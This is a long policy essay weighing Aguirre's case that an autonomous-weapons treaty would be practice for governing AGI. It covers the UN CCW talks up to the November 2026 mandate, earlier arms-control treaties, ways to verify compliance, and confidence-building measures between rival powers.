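Aguirre lists seven parallels between autonomous weapons and AGI. Rivals are likely to race to develop both, and racing is dangerous because it tempts them to neglect safety. Armed forces and national governments are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons; he considers military involvement in AGI possible and government involvement likely. Developers will probably keep their work on both secret, partly because publishing it could help someone do harm. It is unclear who is at fault when a machine programmed to obey the law breaks it. Both technologies may behave in ways that their makers can't predict or stop. Finally, the danger comes at first from the technology's incompetence and later from its competence. A crude weapon might mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, while a very capable one might carry out a badly worded order before anyone could cancel it.

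Aguirre describes arms races as easy to lose and hard to win, since a country can lose by staying out or by competing until everyone is in more danger. He wrote that a treaty on autonomous weapons would set a precedent by recognising that each country gains from some cooperation. A reader objected that recognition isn't enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, both can know that they would gain from cooperating and still fail to cooperate. Aguirre agreed and said he had written unclearly. His claim is then more demanding, because governments would have to learn from a weapons treaty how to keep an agreement stable, which usually means finding a way to check on each other.

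### Is practice necessary, and is this the easy case?

Governing autonomous weapons is valuable as a precedent only if governments need practice to learn to cooperate on AGI, autonomous weapons are easier to practise on than the alternatives, and success with them would carry over to AGI.

Aguirre defends the first premise by arguing that the necessary methods and institutions are unlikely to arise "quickly or from nowhere". He is probably right, but governments already have decades of experience controlling nuclear and chemical weapons, including through international inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws lessons for AI from case studies of such arrangements. Governments can also move fast after a scare. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a partial ban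 on nuclear tests.

Aguirre supported the second premise by pointing to the weapons' unpopularity. In one survey 61% of respondents opposed them and 22% supported them, and in a later European poll 73% supported a treaty. He acknowledged that campaigners had commissioned both surveys and that most people knew little about the subject. AI researchers also strongly opposed an arms race in the weapons. His other reason, weak corporate interest, no longer holds.

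Bogosian rejected the premise of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* in its comment thread. He expected defence companies and national-security concerns to become powerful obstacles, and thought governments would find it easier to agree on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre replied that there might be little to gain from agreement on those subjects if it was easy. He thought only an agreement that matters to militaries would be informative.

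This reply works for internet connectivity but not for supercomputing. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so governments clearly care about computing power, and Bogosian can no longer say that an agreement on it would be easy to reach. Such an agreement would be more relevant to AGI, though, because training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of chips.

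Aguirre wants a case that is easy enough to succeed and important enough to learn from, but these aims conflict. He suggests banning slaughterbots first because they offer major powers relatively little military advantage. For the same reason, a successful ban would not show whether armies would give up a weapon they badly want, and AGI could be the most useful military technology ever built.

### Landmines and biological weapons

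Bogosian asked whether anyone had learned much from the Ottawa Treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, that would help countries coordinate on AGI. He answered, "I don't know. Maybe." He thought the treaty might hold lessons for regulating autonomous weapons, so his doubt was mainly about applying them to AGI.

The treaty does show that negotiators can draw a workable legal line between a weapon that an operator triggers and one that its victim triggers. It bans mines that explode when a person steps on or approaches them, but permits mines that a soldier sets off by remote command. It also leaves out anti-vehicle mines, much as Aguirre would treat weapons against vehicles separately from weapons against people.

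The landmine treaty's membership is a discouraging precedent for governing AGI. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A landmine ban can save many lives without them, but an AGI agreement without the United States and China would omit the two countries most likely to build AGI. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, joined the landmine treaty when they felt safe. In 2025 they gave notice that they would leave because they thought they might need mines.

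Aguirre called landmines the wrong analogy and preferred the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the United States, Russia and China have joined. He argued in the LessWrong comments on *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that the convention had made the world more stable and had probably helped the biotechnology industry by keeping it from being associated with horrifying weapons. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) conclude in *The INTENT Framework* that the convention's broad definition, which depends on what someone intends to do with an organism, can adapt to new technology. A rule for AI would need similar flexibility, since a list of forbidden models would soon be out of date.

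But the convention does poorly on Aguirre's own test, that an agreement has to matter to militaries. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, when his administration thought them nearly useless in war. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says they are easy to create but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. Governments gave up a weapon that most of their generals could do without, but autonomous weapons are already useful, and armies are buying more of them.

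The convention's larger weakness is that nobody checks whether members comply. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, it has no formal inspection process. Members share information voluntarily and deal with suspected violations by consulting one another. The Soviet Union, which helped negotiate the convention, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it, until defectors exposed it. The convention is therefore good evidence that rival powers can sign an agreement about a dangerous technology, but it gives little reason to expect that they will keep it.

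AI would be at least as hard to check. A definition based on intent is flexible, but inspectors can't see intent. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and the same data centre can train a model for drug research or for war. Autonomous weapons have this problem too, as the Altius drone shows.

Undetected cheating might also do more harm with AGI than with biological weapons. The Soviet programme caused an anthrax leak in 1979 that killed dozens of people, but it never led to a biological attack on another country. If people who fear losing control of AGI are right, one government that secretly built one could endanger everyone, so an agreement that worked as well as the Biological Weapons Convention might not be good enough.

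Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have found it very hard to add checks later. The United States rejected a proposed verification protocol in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the proposal can't create a verification regime that members have not agreed to, though it could help them collect and interpret information. If governments settled for an autonomous-weapons treaty without inspections, they might be left with that treaty for just as long, and might copy it for AGI.

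Aguirre could have made a better argument from the history of biological and chemical weapons. Although the Biological Weapons Convention was weak, it committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and in 1993 governments opened the stronger Chemical Weapons Convention for signature, with an international inspectorate to enforce it. But the second treaty came 21 years after the first, and diplomats had treated chemical and biological weapons as closely related since the 1920s. Autonomous weapons and AGI are much less alike, and AGI may arrive in less than 21 years.

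### Whether the lessons would transfer

Ben, a commenter on LessWrong, doubted that a treaty about warfare would be the right tool for AGI. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful system would come from efforts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services. Aguirre conceded that if AGI developed firmly in the private sector, with governments in a secondary role, work on autonomous weapons would be "less relevant and precedent-setting". Bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets economic standards, would then matter more. Aguirre defended the weapons work as preparation for one of several possible futures. Private companies have since built the most capable models, so his concession matters more now, although governments could still take a larger role.

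Bogosian also objected that a ban would give governments practice at the wrong thing. He wrote that "we don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI" but for developing it safely. In 2019 he had argued that armies hold AI to unusually high standards because it may kill people, and that those standards could spread to civilian systems. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wanted to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on non-lethal weapons and defences. He wanted governments to practise deciding together which human decisions they may hand over to machines, and enforcing what they decided.

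How strong Bogosian's objection is depends on what one wants for AGI. In October 2025 Aguirre's institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Its signatories have good reason to practice prohibiting a technology, more than people who want AGI built soon but carefully.

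A weak treaty could set a bad precedent. Ben worried that someone in an office would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop by pressing "confirm" every time, without really understanding what the system was doing. Governments that accepted this for weapons might accept it for more powerful AI.

The technical lessons may not transfer well either. Aguirre proposed studying whether a system can be predictable to its owner without being easy for an enemy to exploit. Another commenter replied that designers of AGI should not expect to face an adversary unless things had already gone disastrously wrong.

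### Military exemptions in civilian AI law

Aguirre observed in 2020 that civilian institutions tend to leave out military questions because this makes agreement easier. He thought that in doing so they failed to address the conflicts that would drive the most dangerous kind of AGI race. Two major legal instruments have since left out military questions too.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Its preamble states that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU therefore left the regulation of autonomous weapons to international negotiators, who had been discussing it at the UN for ten years without agreeing on a treaty.

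The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on who makes it, so it is narrower than it may appear. A company that sells the same general-purpose model to hospitals and armies must still follow the Act in its civilian business. If AGI starts as a commercial product, European law would cover much of it, but a system that a government built solely for defence would be exempt.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence entirely and doesn't require the countries that join it to apply it to activities that protect their national security. The Council's founding statute of 1949 put defence outside its remit, so the defence exclusion is not a reaction to the dispute over autonomous weapons.

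These agreements support both men's arguments. Bogosian was right that governments would find it easier to agree on civilian AI, and they didn't need a weapons treaty first. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, also signed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of advanced AI. But Aguirre was right about the drawback. The binding rules were easier to agree on partly because they put no limits on armies.

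There is little evidence that work on autonomous weapons has influenced wider AI policy. The most plausible example is the idea of human control, which campaigners promoted at the UN and which reappeared in the 2024 US–China statement on nuclear launch. But the link is doubtful, because the United States had already announced a similar policy for its own nuclear forces in 2022.

### The costs of failure and campaigning

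A long failure could also set a precedent, by convincing officials that nobody can govern AI. The UN talks had been going on for eight years when Russell (2022) counted 30 countries in favour of a treaty, and they have yet to produce one. Officials don't seem to have drawn that conclusion so far, since they kept negotiating civilian agreements while the weapons talks stalled. This is only partly good news for Aguirre, because if governments treat military and civilian AI as separate subjects, failure in one may not discourage them in the other, but success may not help much either.

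Campaigning might also use up goodwill that AI-safety advocates will need later. Ben feared that a treaty would achieve little and exhaust the willingness of countries and companies to accept global rules. Aguirre doubted that goodwill was limited and expected each agreement to make the next one easier. But he acknowledged that goodwill might work like political capital in a legislature, and said that if he had to choose, a sensible treaty on powerful AI would be more important.

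Oliver, another LessWrong commenter, was more concerned about trust. The same people and organisations work on autonomous weapons and on AGI, so he thought officials who saw them push a bad rule for weapons would be less likely to listen to them about AGI. He criticised Aguirre's institute for releasing dramatic videos before it had worked out which regulations would help and how they might backfire. Aguirre answered that armies will adopt some policy on autonomous weapons anyway, and that it would probably be worse without advice from people who understand AI.

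Aguirre had also heard that campaigning antagonises the American military and government, which could reduce advocates' influence on other matters. He called this "terribly misguided". He argued that limits on autonomous weapons would serve American security, and that officials risk overlooking this because they hear too little from AI experts. He also said that the government and the military contain many groups with different interests.

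His last point is the strongest, since one official who dislikes the campaign can't block advocates' access to everyone else in Washington. Advocates can also divide the work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, founded partly with effective-altruist money, can advise officials while the Future of Life Institute campaigns. This protects access only if officials distinguish between the two organizations, which is harder when the same people speak for both causes.

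Neither Aguirre nor his critics gave an example of a defence ministry that had stopped listening to AI-safety researchers because of the campaign. The nearest case is Google, which left Project Maven after its employees protested in 2018. The protesters lost any influence they might have had over the project. But they had refused to help build a military system, which is likely to reduce access more than asking governments for a treaty would.

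## A binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Governments have not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons, so nobody can yet test whether one would set a useful precedent. Diplomats have discussed one at the United Nations since 2014, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years. Campaigners want a narrower treaty than the slogan "stop killer robots" suggests.

### What the treaty would contain

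The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war and helps people caught up in armed conflict, wants most autonomous weapons to remain legal. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it calls for a ban on those that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. It wants governments to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. The Future of Life Institute and Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups, campaign for the same combination of bans and limits.

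A weapon is unpredictable in this sense if its users can't adequately understand or foresee what it will do, for example because its software keeps learning after they switch it on. The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 also proposes that the permitted weapons attack only "military objectives by nature". Under the laws of war, a tank is a military objective by nature, while a school becomes a military objective only if soldiers use it to fight.

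The Phalanx gun would almost certainly remain legal under these rules, because it protects only a small area around one ship and its crew can switch it off. But in 1991 a Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse missiles, and some rounds hit the Missouri. The proposed limits wouldn't prevent every error like this, but they would keep the damage close to the ship.

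The Harpy is a harder case. Military radars are legitimate targets by nature, and although the Harpy may kill the people operating a radar, it doesn't search for them, so the ban would not cover it as long as its users could predict what it would do. But a Harpy can circle for hours, and the officer who launches it doesn't know which radar it will find. The limits would probably allow an attack on a known air-defence belt for a short period, but not an afternoon-long flight over a city, where it might find an airport's radar.

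The ban would make it illegal to use a drone that selects people as targets, however accurate it was. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a camera may not show reliably whether a man is giving up or reaching for a rifle. Armies would lose the benefit that Aguirre conceded, since they could no longer use such a drone even if it was better than their own soldiers at sparing the wounded. The ban would not cover a drone that loses its signal after a pilot has locked it onto a particular soldier, because a human chose that target.

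An army might try to evade the ban on targeting people by programming its drones to attack motorcycles instead of their riders. Limiting targets to military objectives by nature would close that loophole, since a motorcycle is an ordinary civilian vehicle even when a soldier is riding it.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which applies to wars, including civil wars, but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A new protocol to the convention could therefore leave a ruler free to send autonomous weapons against protesters. Governments could instead negotiate a separate treaty that also covers police use.

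### How one state can block a protocol

The CCW is a framework to which members attach separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each of its 128 members chooses which protocols to accept. The members decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal.

A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can decline to join it, but the consensus rule also lets it stop other governments from adopting one. Opponents have worked hard to do this, perhaps because they expect a treaty to hurt them even if they stay out, by discouraging customers and allies or by making their refusal conspicuous. Their efforts are modest evidence for the campaigners' belief that a treaty can influence non-members.

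The ICRC's favourite precedent is the protocol on blinding lasers, which members adopted in 1995, before armies were using the weapons widely. The United States, Russia and China all accepted it. But armies could easily do without blinding lasers, as they could with biological weapons.

CCW members haven't banned or restricted another type of weapon since the 1990s, though in 2003 they adopted a protocol on clearing up unexploded munitions. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, is therefore slightly unfair in stating that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in thirty years.

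### Twelve years of talks

Informal CCW meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the ICRC (2021) complained of "missed opportunities" but said it was confident that states would find a path to a binding treaty the following year, which they did not. In 2023 CCW members asked the experts to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding.

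The experts met for thirty days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, and worked from a draft that he kept revising. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally described autonomous weapons as combinations of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. At the start of the March 2026 session, over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By the end of the week the number was over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

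On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. In den Bosch presented it to diplomats the following week and called it "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a definition of the weapons, a requirement for human judgment and control, and ways to reduce risk and hold people responsible.

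Other delegates at the meeting described the concessions behind the agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil said the final text had weaker prohibitions and no longer referred to reliable, predictable and traceable weapons. These changes matter a great deal to the campaigners, because a ban on unpredictable weapons depends on governments agreeing that weapons should be predictable.

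RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about fifteen hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-preselected targets before a strike. The American delegate nevertheless told the September meeting that the group had made "tremendous progress" on the human element. Both accounts can be accurate, because governments can agree on what human control means without requiring a person to approve each target.

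### The October vote and the November conference

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no government can veto its resolutions. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a draft from 21 countries without nuclear weapons, refers to those resolutions. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations.

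The ICRC reported that 163 states voted for the resolution. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. Such a resolution shows governments' positions but doesn't oblige them to negotiate.

Support for a binding treaty is broad but hard to count. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) lists 130 countries that have backed one at some point. The coalition later counted more than 95 that expressed support during the November conference. A country could also vote for negotiations in October without having decided whether the result should be binding.

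Before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. They wanted governments to agree on its text within a year, RBC-Ukraine reports. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for the same timetable. The United States offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

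Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first morning by objecting to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. Russia's representative promised the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, "full, positive and constructive support", but six hours after the objection Thöni was still looking for a solution.

The delegates reached a compromise early on Saturday 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni said that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate calls for developing an instrument instead. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to develop it and will then recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. They must again work by consensus, so any opponent can still veto its contents or legal form.

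Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. The ICRC, however, said governments had missed an opportunity. The same procedural disputes prevented the conference from reviewing how well members were following the CCW's existing rules, at a time when wars were killing many civilians.

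### Who blocked the negotiations

At the September meeting, Russia's delegate said that existing humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He thought the weapons could reduce harm in war. He accepted that humans must control them, but wanted each state to decide how.

The American delegate objected on different grounds, saying the experts needed several more years, with more meetings and specialised subgroups, to work out how existing law applies and when an army should review a weapon it has modified. Both are real technical questions, but a delegation can always find another one to study. Austria warned that further discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes.

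Israel voted against the October resolution, and the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists it with the United States and Russia as an opponent of the plan for a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that all three had objected earlier, in 2025, to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which Britain, Germany and Australia supported. Russia considered the phrase too subjective, and the United States said it was new and not required by existing law.

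Press accounts disagree about who was most to blame in November. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists accused Russia and the United States of obstruction but thought most of it came from Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had delayed the talks deliberately and in bad faith, while the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) blames Russia, the United States and Israel together.

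Separating procedure from substance resolves much of this disagreement. Russia clearly did the most to disrupt the meeting, but the United States also opposed a binding result, and under the consensus rule its objection alone would have been enough to block one. Campaigners who put all their effort into embarrassing Russia would therefore still have had to change American policy.

Resistance may extend beyond those three governments. Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, report that Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea preferred a non-binding agreement. But the same Guardian report lists European and NATO members, along with China and Iran, among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Some of these governments may be prepared to negotiate without having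 decided to accept binding rules.

China's position is especially unclear. Its delegate supported developing rules in September but asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, and China then abstained in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". While others are blocking the treaty, China can appear more cooperative than the United States without giving anything up.

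### Checking compliance

A ban on a function is harder to enforce than a ban on an object. An inspector can count landmines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them. But as the Altius shows, whether a drone needs a pilot's approval may depend only on its settings, which an army could change after the inspector left.

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. For each attack, the army would store the video and the operator's command. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and send only the code to an international body. If another government later alleged an illegal attack, the army could hand over the recording, and the body could check whether it matched the code.

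This would reveal few secrets in peacetime and make it hard to edit the evidence afterwards. But it couldn't show that the original recording was accurate, or that the army had reported every attack. An operator who approved each target without looking would still leave perfect records. Scale is also a problem, because an army like Ukraine's can fly hundreds of thousands of drone missions in a month.

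Investigators could also examine captured drones. A drone with software for recognising people and no way to receive commands would be strong evidence of a violation. But most drones would have both the software and a radio, and wreckage may not reveal whether the software or a human operator controlled the final attack.

Checks could still be useful without catching every violation. An army might hide a few hundred illegal drones, but a factory making 200,000 of them would need many workers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. This is only moderately reassuring, because the Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years.

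Governments often sign arms treaties without strong verification. The blinding-laser protocol has no inspectors, and members of the landmine treaty mostly rely on one another's annual reports. This works when one member's cheating would not seriously endanger another. It would work less well between the United States and China, since each would fear that the other was secretly preparing faster weapons for a war over Taiwan.

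### The case for spending the money elsewhere

The events of November 2026 support Founders Pledge's judgment that a formal ban is less tractable than confidence-building measures between rival powers. The campaign had a draft text and the support of over a hundred governments, the ICRC and the UN secretary-general, but it still didn't get a mandate to negotiate. With so many organisations already involved, one more donor would probably make little difference unless it paid for something they lacked, such as research on verification.

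At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate said that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most able to build and use the weapons stayed out. The damage from their absence would depend on which danger the treaty is meant to reduce.

A treaty without the United States and Russia would do very little to reduce the risk of war between nuclear powers. It would not slow down their forces in a crisis, and its main ban would not cover weapons that attack ships, aircraft or other drones anyway. It could do more to prevent drone massacres. Aguirre thought the most likely buyers of a huge swarm were smaller states, and most of those voted for negotiations in October. If they and their suppliers joined, the market would shrink. But Israel, a major drone exporter, voted against negotiations, and it is uncertain whether China and Turkey would join.

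Bogosian's more serious complaint is that campaigning could do harm. Activists can pressure politicians, companies and engineers in democracies, but they have far less influence in Russia or China. If the campaign succeeds only where people are free to protest, it will weaken democracies relative to their rivals. The obvious example is Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, since no Russian company faced a similar revolt.

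Campaigners can answer that they want rules for every country, not restraint by the West alone. They have also had little influence on the United States, where Palantir took over Google's military work and the Pentagon has kept expanding its drone forces. A sceptic can't easily argue both that the campaign achieves nothing and that it is disarming America. One-sided restraint is a greater danger for smaller democracies, which are more likely to sign a treaty and obey it while a hostile neighbour does neither.

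Aguirre's argument that large armies would give up little under a narrow ban was more convincing in 2020 than it is now, when drones cause most of the Russian losses that Ukraine records. Under such a ban, an army that relies on small drones to stop infantry could still have pilots choose each soldier to target and let software finish the attack. But it would lose the ability to send out a large swarm with almost no pilots, which becomes more valuable as an army runs short of people.

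The Guardian lists Ukraine among the governments that supported a new protocol or would accept one. Ukraine may have concluded that it could fight under the proposed rules, or it may have wanted to please its European supporters. It also risked little, because nobody had yet decided what the protocol would forbid.

### Ways around the veto

Campaigners have three ways to start negotiations without unanimous agreement. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW, under which any member can propose a new protocol in writing. The secretary-general then asks the other members for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agrees, he must call a conference open to all countries. Panama told the September meeting that this option was worth exploring.

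Article 8 guarantees a conference, but that conference might not produce a treaty. It must adopt any protocol in the same way that governments adopted the original convention in 1980, which was by consensus. Opponents could therefore attend, insist that consensus was still required, and block the protocol.

The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt that treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Sympathetic governments could also negotiate a treaty on their own, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. In 1996 Canada invited willing countries to sign a landmine ban by the end of 1997. Norway led the talks on cluster munitions, which took about fifteen months.

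The speed of those talks supports Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who rejected the American plan for a five-year process by arguing that governments can negotiate treaties in fifteen months. But the talks moved fast partly because the main opponents did not take part. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against taking the subject outside the CCW. India and South Korea also feared that a separate process would divide governments and produce competing rules.

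A binding treaty for some states could coexist with a weaker agreement for all. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, complains that policymakers have become stuck on whether to have a treaty at all. Switzerland has said it would accept a combination of binding and non-binding rules. Such a combination might keep the United States involved, but it would also let governments put the rules they most dislike in the non-binding part.

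### The record on landmines and cluster munitions

The ICRC cites the landmine and cluster-munition treaties as proof that bans can succeed. Both treaties have clearly changed their members' behavior. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines, but by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to.

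The United States never joined the treaty, but for thirty years after the 1991 Gulf War it apparently used only one anti-personnel mine, in Afghanistan in 2002. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed to this. Congress stopped exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed, and American forces fought few wars in which such mines would have helped them much. President Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, and President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 he agreed to give anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

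Cluster munitions followed a similar course. Textron, the last American company to make them, announced in 2016 that it would stop, saying the political climate had made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales. This is good evidence that stigma can affect a company in a country outside the treaty. But the army kept its old stocks, and in July 2023 the United States began sending them to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells.

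Russia shows much less sign of restraint. It joined neither treaty, and since 2022 it has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine and fired cluster munitions at Ukrainian cities. Myanmar hasn't joined the landmine treaty either, and its army has kept using mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 a year in the early 2010s, but rose to 5,757 in 2023.

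Stigma therefore seems to work best on governments and companies that care about their reputation and can manage without the weapon. This partly supports both sides, because a treaty could discourage companies in non-member countries from selling slaughterbots but would probably restrain the United States more than Russia, as Bogosian feared.

Recent withdrawals show that even members may not stay bound. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. Ukraine, another member of the landmine treaty, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty doesn't allow a country at war to withdraw.

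The five governments that left the mine ban treaty gave the six months' notice it requires instead of secretly acquiring mines, which suggests that they took their promises seriously. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to attract the same countries while Russia is still fighting in Ukraine, and some of them may see drones as their best defence against a larger army.

Negotiators could make joining a treaty less risky by letting members use a banned weapon against an enemy that had used it first. Many governments reserved this right when they joined the 1925 ban on using chemical weapons. The exception would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons. Doctors and chemists can usually establish that an army has used poison gas, but a government under attack might not be able to prove that software, rather than a remote pilot, had chosen the victims.

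## Confidence-building measures and talks between rival powers

One or two governments can easily block a hundred others in the UN talks. In 2022 Founders Pledge had already advised donors to concentrate on strategic risks, including the effect of autonomous systems on nuclear stability, and to start with the states most likely to build the weapons before trying to include everyone.

These principles lead to confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and rules of conduct, which lower the risk that rivals misread each other without limiting their weapons. Rivals share an interest in avoiding a war that neither side wants. The United States, Russia and China would also have to concede much less under such measures than under a ban. Founders Pledge adds that these measures have a record of regulating technologies that armies find useful.

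The argument assumes that a war could start by mistake. Thomas Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, concedes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that few major wars have grown out of an accidental clash. He suggests the best example may be the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns convinced Americans that North Vietnamese boats had attacked them, and the United States then escalated its war in Vietnam. Even this was only partly a mistake, because the defence secretary appears to have misled Congress about it.

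Shugart expects the danger to be greater between the United States and China. A clash would probably happen in waters that China claims and America considers international, so each government would blame the other. Firing first is also a bigger advantage in missile battles at sea than it was in older naval battles.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often steered at each other to make the other give way, and their aircraft flew low over each other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972.

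The agreement required captains to obey the international rules for avoiding collisions and to keep their distance when watching the other side's ships. It barred them from aiming guns or missiles at passing ships in mock attacks and from shining searchlights on their bridges. It did not limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. According to a summary of the communication rules on Russia Matters, a Harvard website, ships had to signal when they were about to launch or land aircraft and when submarines were exercising nearby. Each side also had to broadcast warnings to mariners three to five days ahead. Naval attachés passed on complaints, and officers from both navies met every year to review the incidents, which kept most disputes away from politicians and the press.

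According to CNAS, collisions and near-collisions between the two navies became less frequent and less severe, but they did not stop. Relations between the governments were also improving in 1972, so the agreement may not have been the only cause. Better evidence that the agreement helped is that the officers kept meeting in the early 1980s, when relations were bad again. The agreement could prevent careless or reckless seamanship but not collisions that a government had ordered, as in February 1988, when two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

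The Dutch research institute HCSS (2021) argues that the 1972 model does not suit cyberspace. Destroyer crews can see each other's flags and movements, but hackers can hide who they are and what they do. Autonomous drones fall in between, since another navy can watch where a drone goes but can't see the software that steers it.

### A similar agreement for autonomous systems

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the rules European states developed for attacking and capturing ships in wartime. Captains spent months unable to receive new orders, so governments needed rules about which ships captains could attack, how to mark their own ships, and how to treat captured crews. A drone that has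 lost contact with its owner raises some of the same problems.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss some measures as parts of this agreement and others separately, but a government could negotiate them together. The simplest measure is to share information. Each side would tell the other when it was sending autonomous systems into a disputed area, and a hotline would let officers discuss an incident while it was happening. Private conversations also put less pressure on governments to look tough. But a navy that announces its patrols makes them easier to avoid or ambush, so it would probably reveal that drones were in an area but not what they were doing there.

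Drones could also signal how autonomous they are, using paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to a fighter pilot who tips a wing to show the missiles underneath. The comparison is imperfect, because the other pilot can see the missiles, while a light on a drone shows only what its owner chooses. An owner could mark a piloted drone as autonomous to scare others away. Even an honest signal might mislead a foreign captain, since operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated weapons and the captain would know less than they did.

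Governments could keep autonomous systems out of some places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes or waters that two countries claim. But the most dangerous places are often those where neither side will accept a restriction that might weaken its claim. Shugart later suggested a more flexible version, in which either side could announce during a crisis that drones in a certain area would be unarmed.

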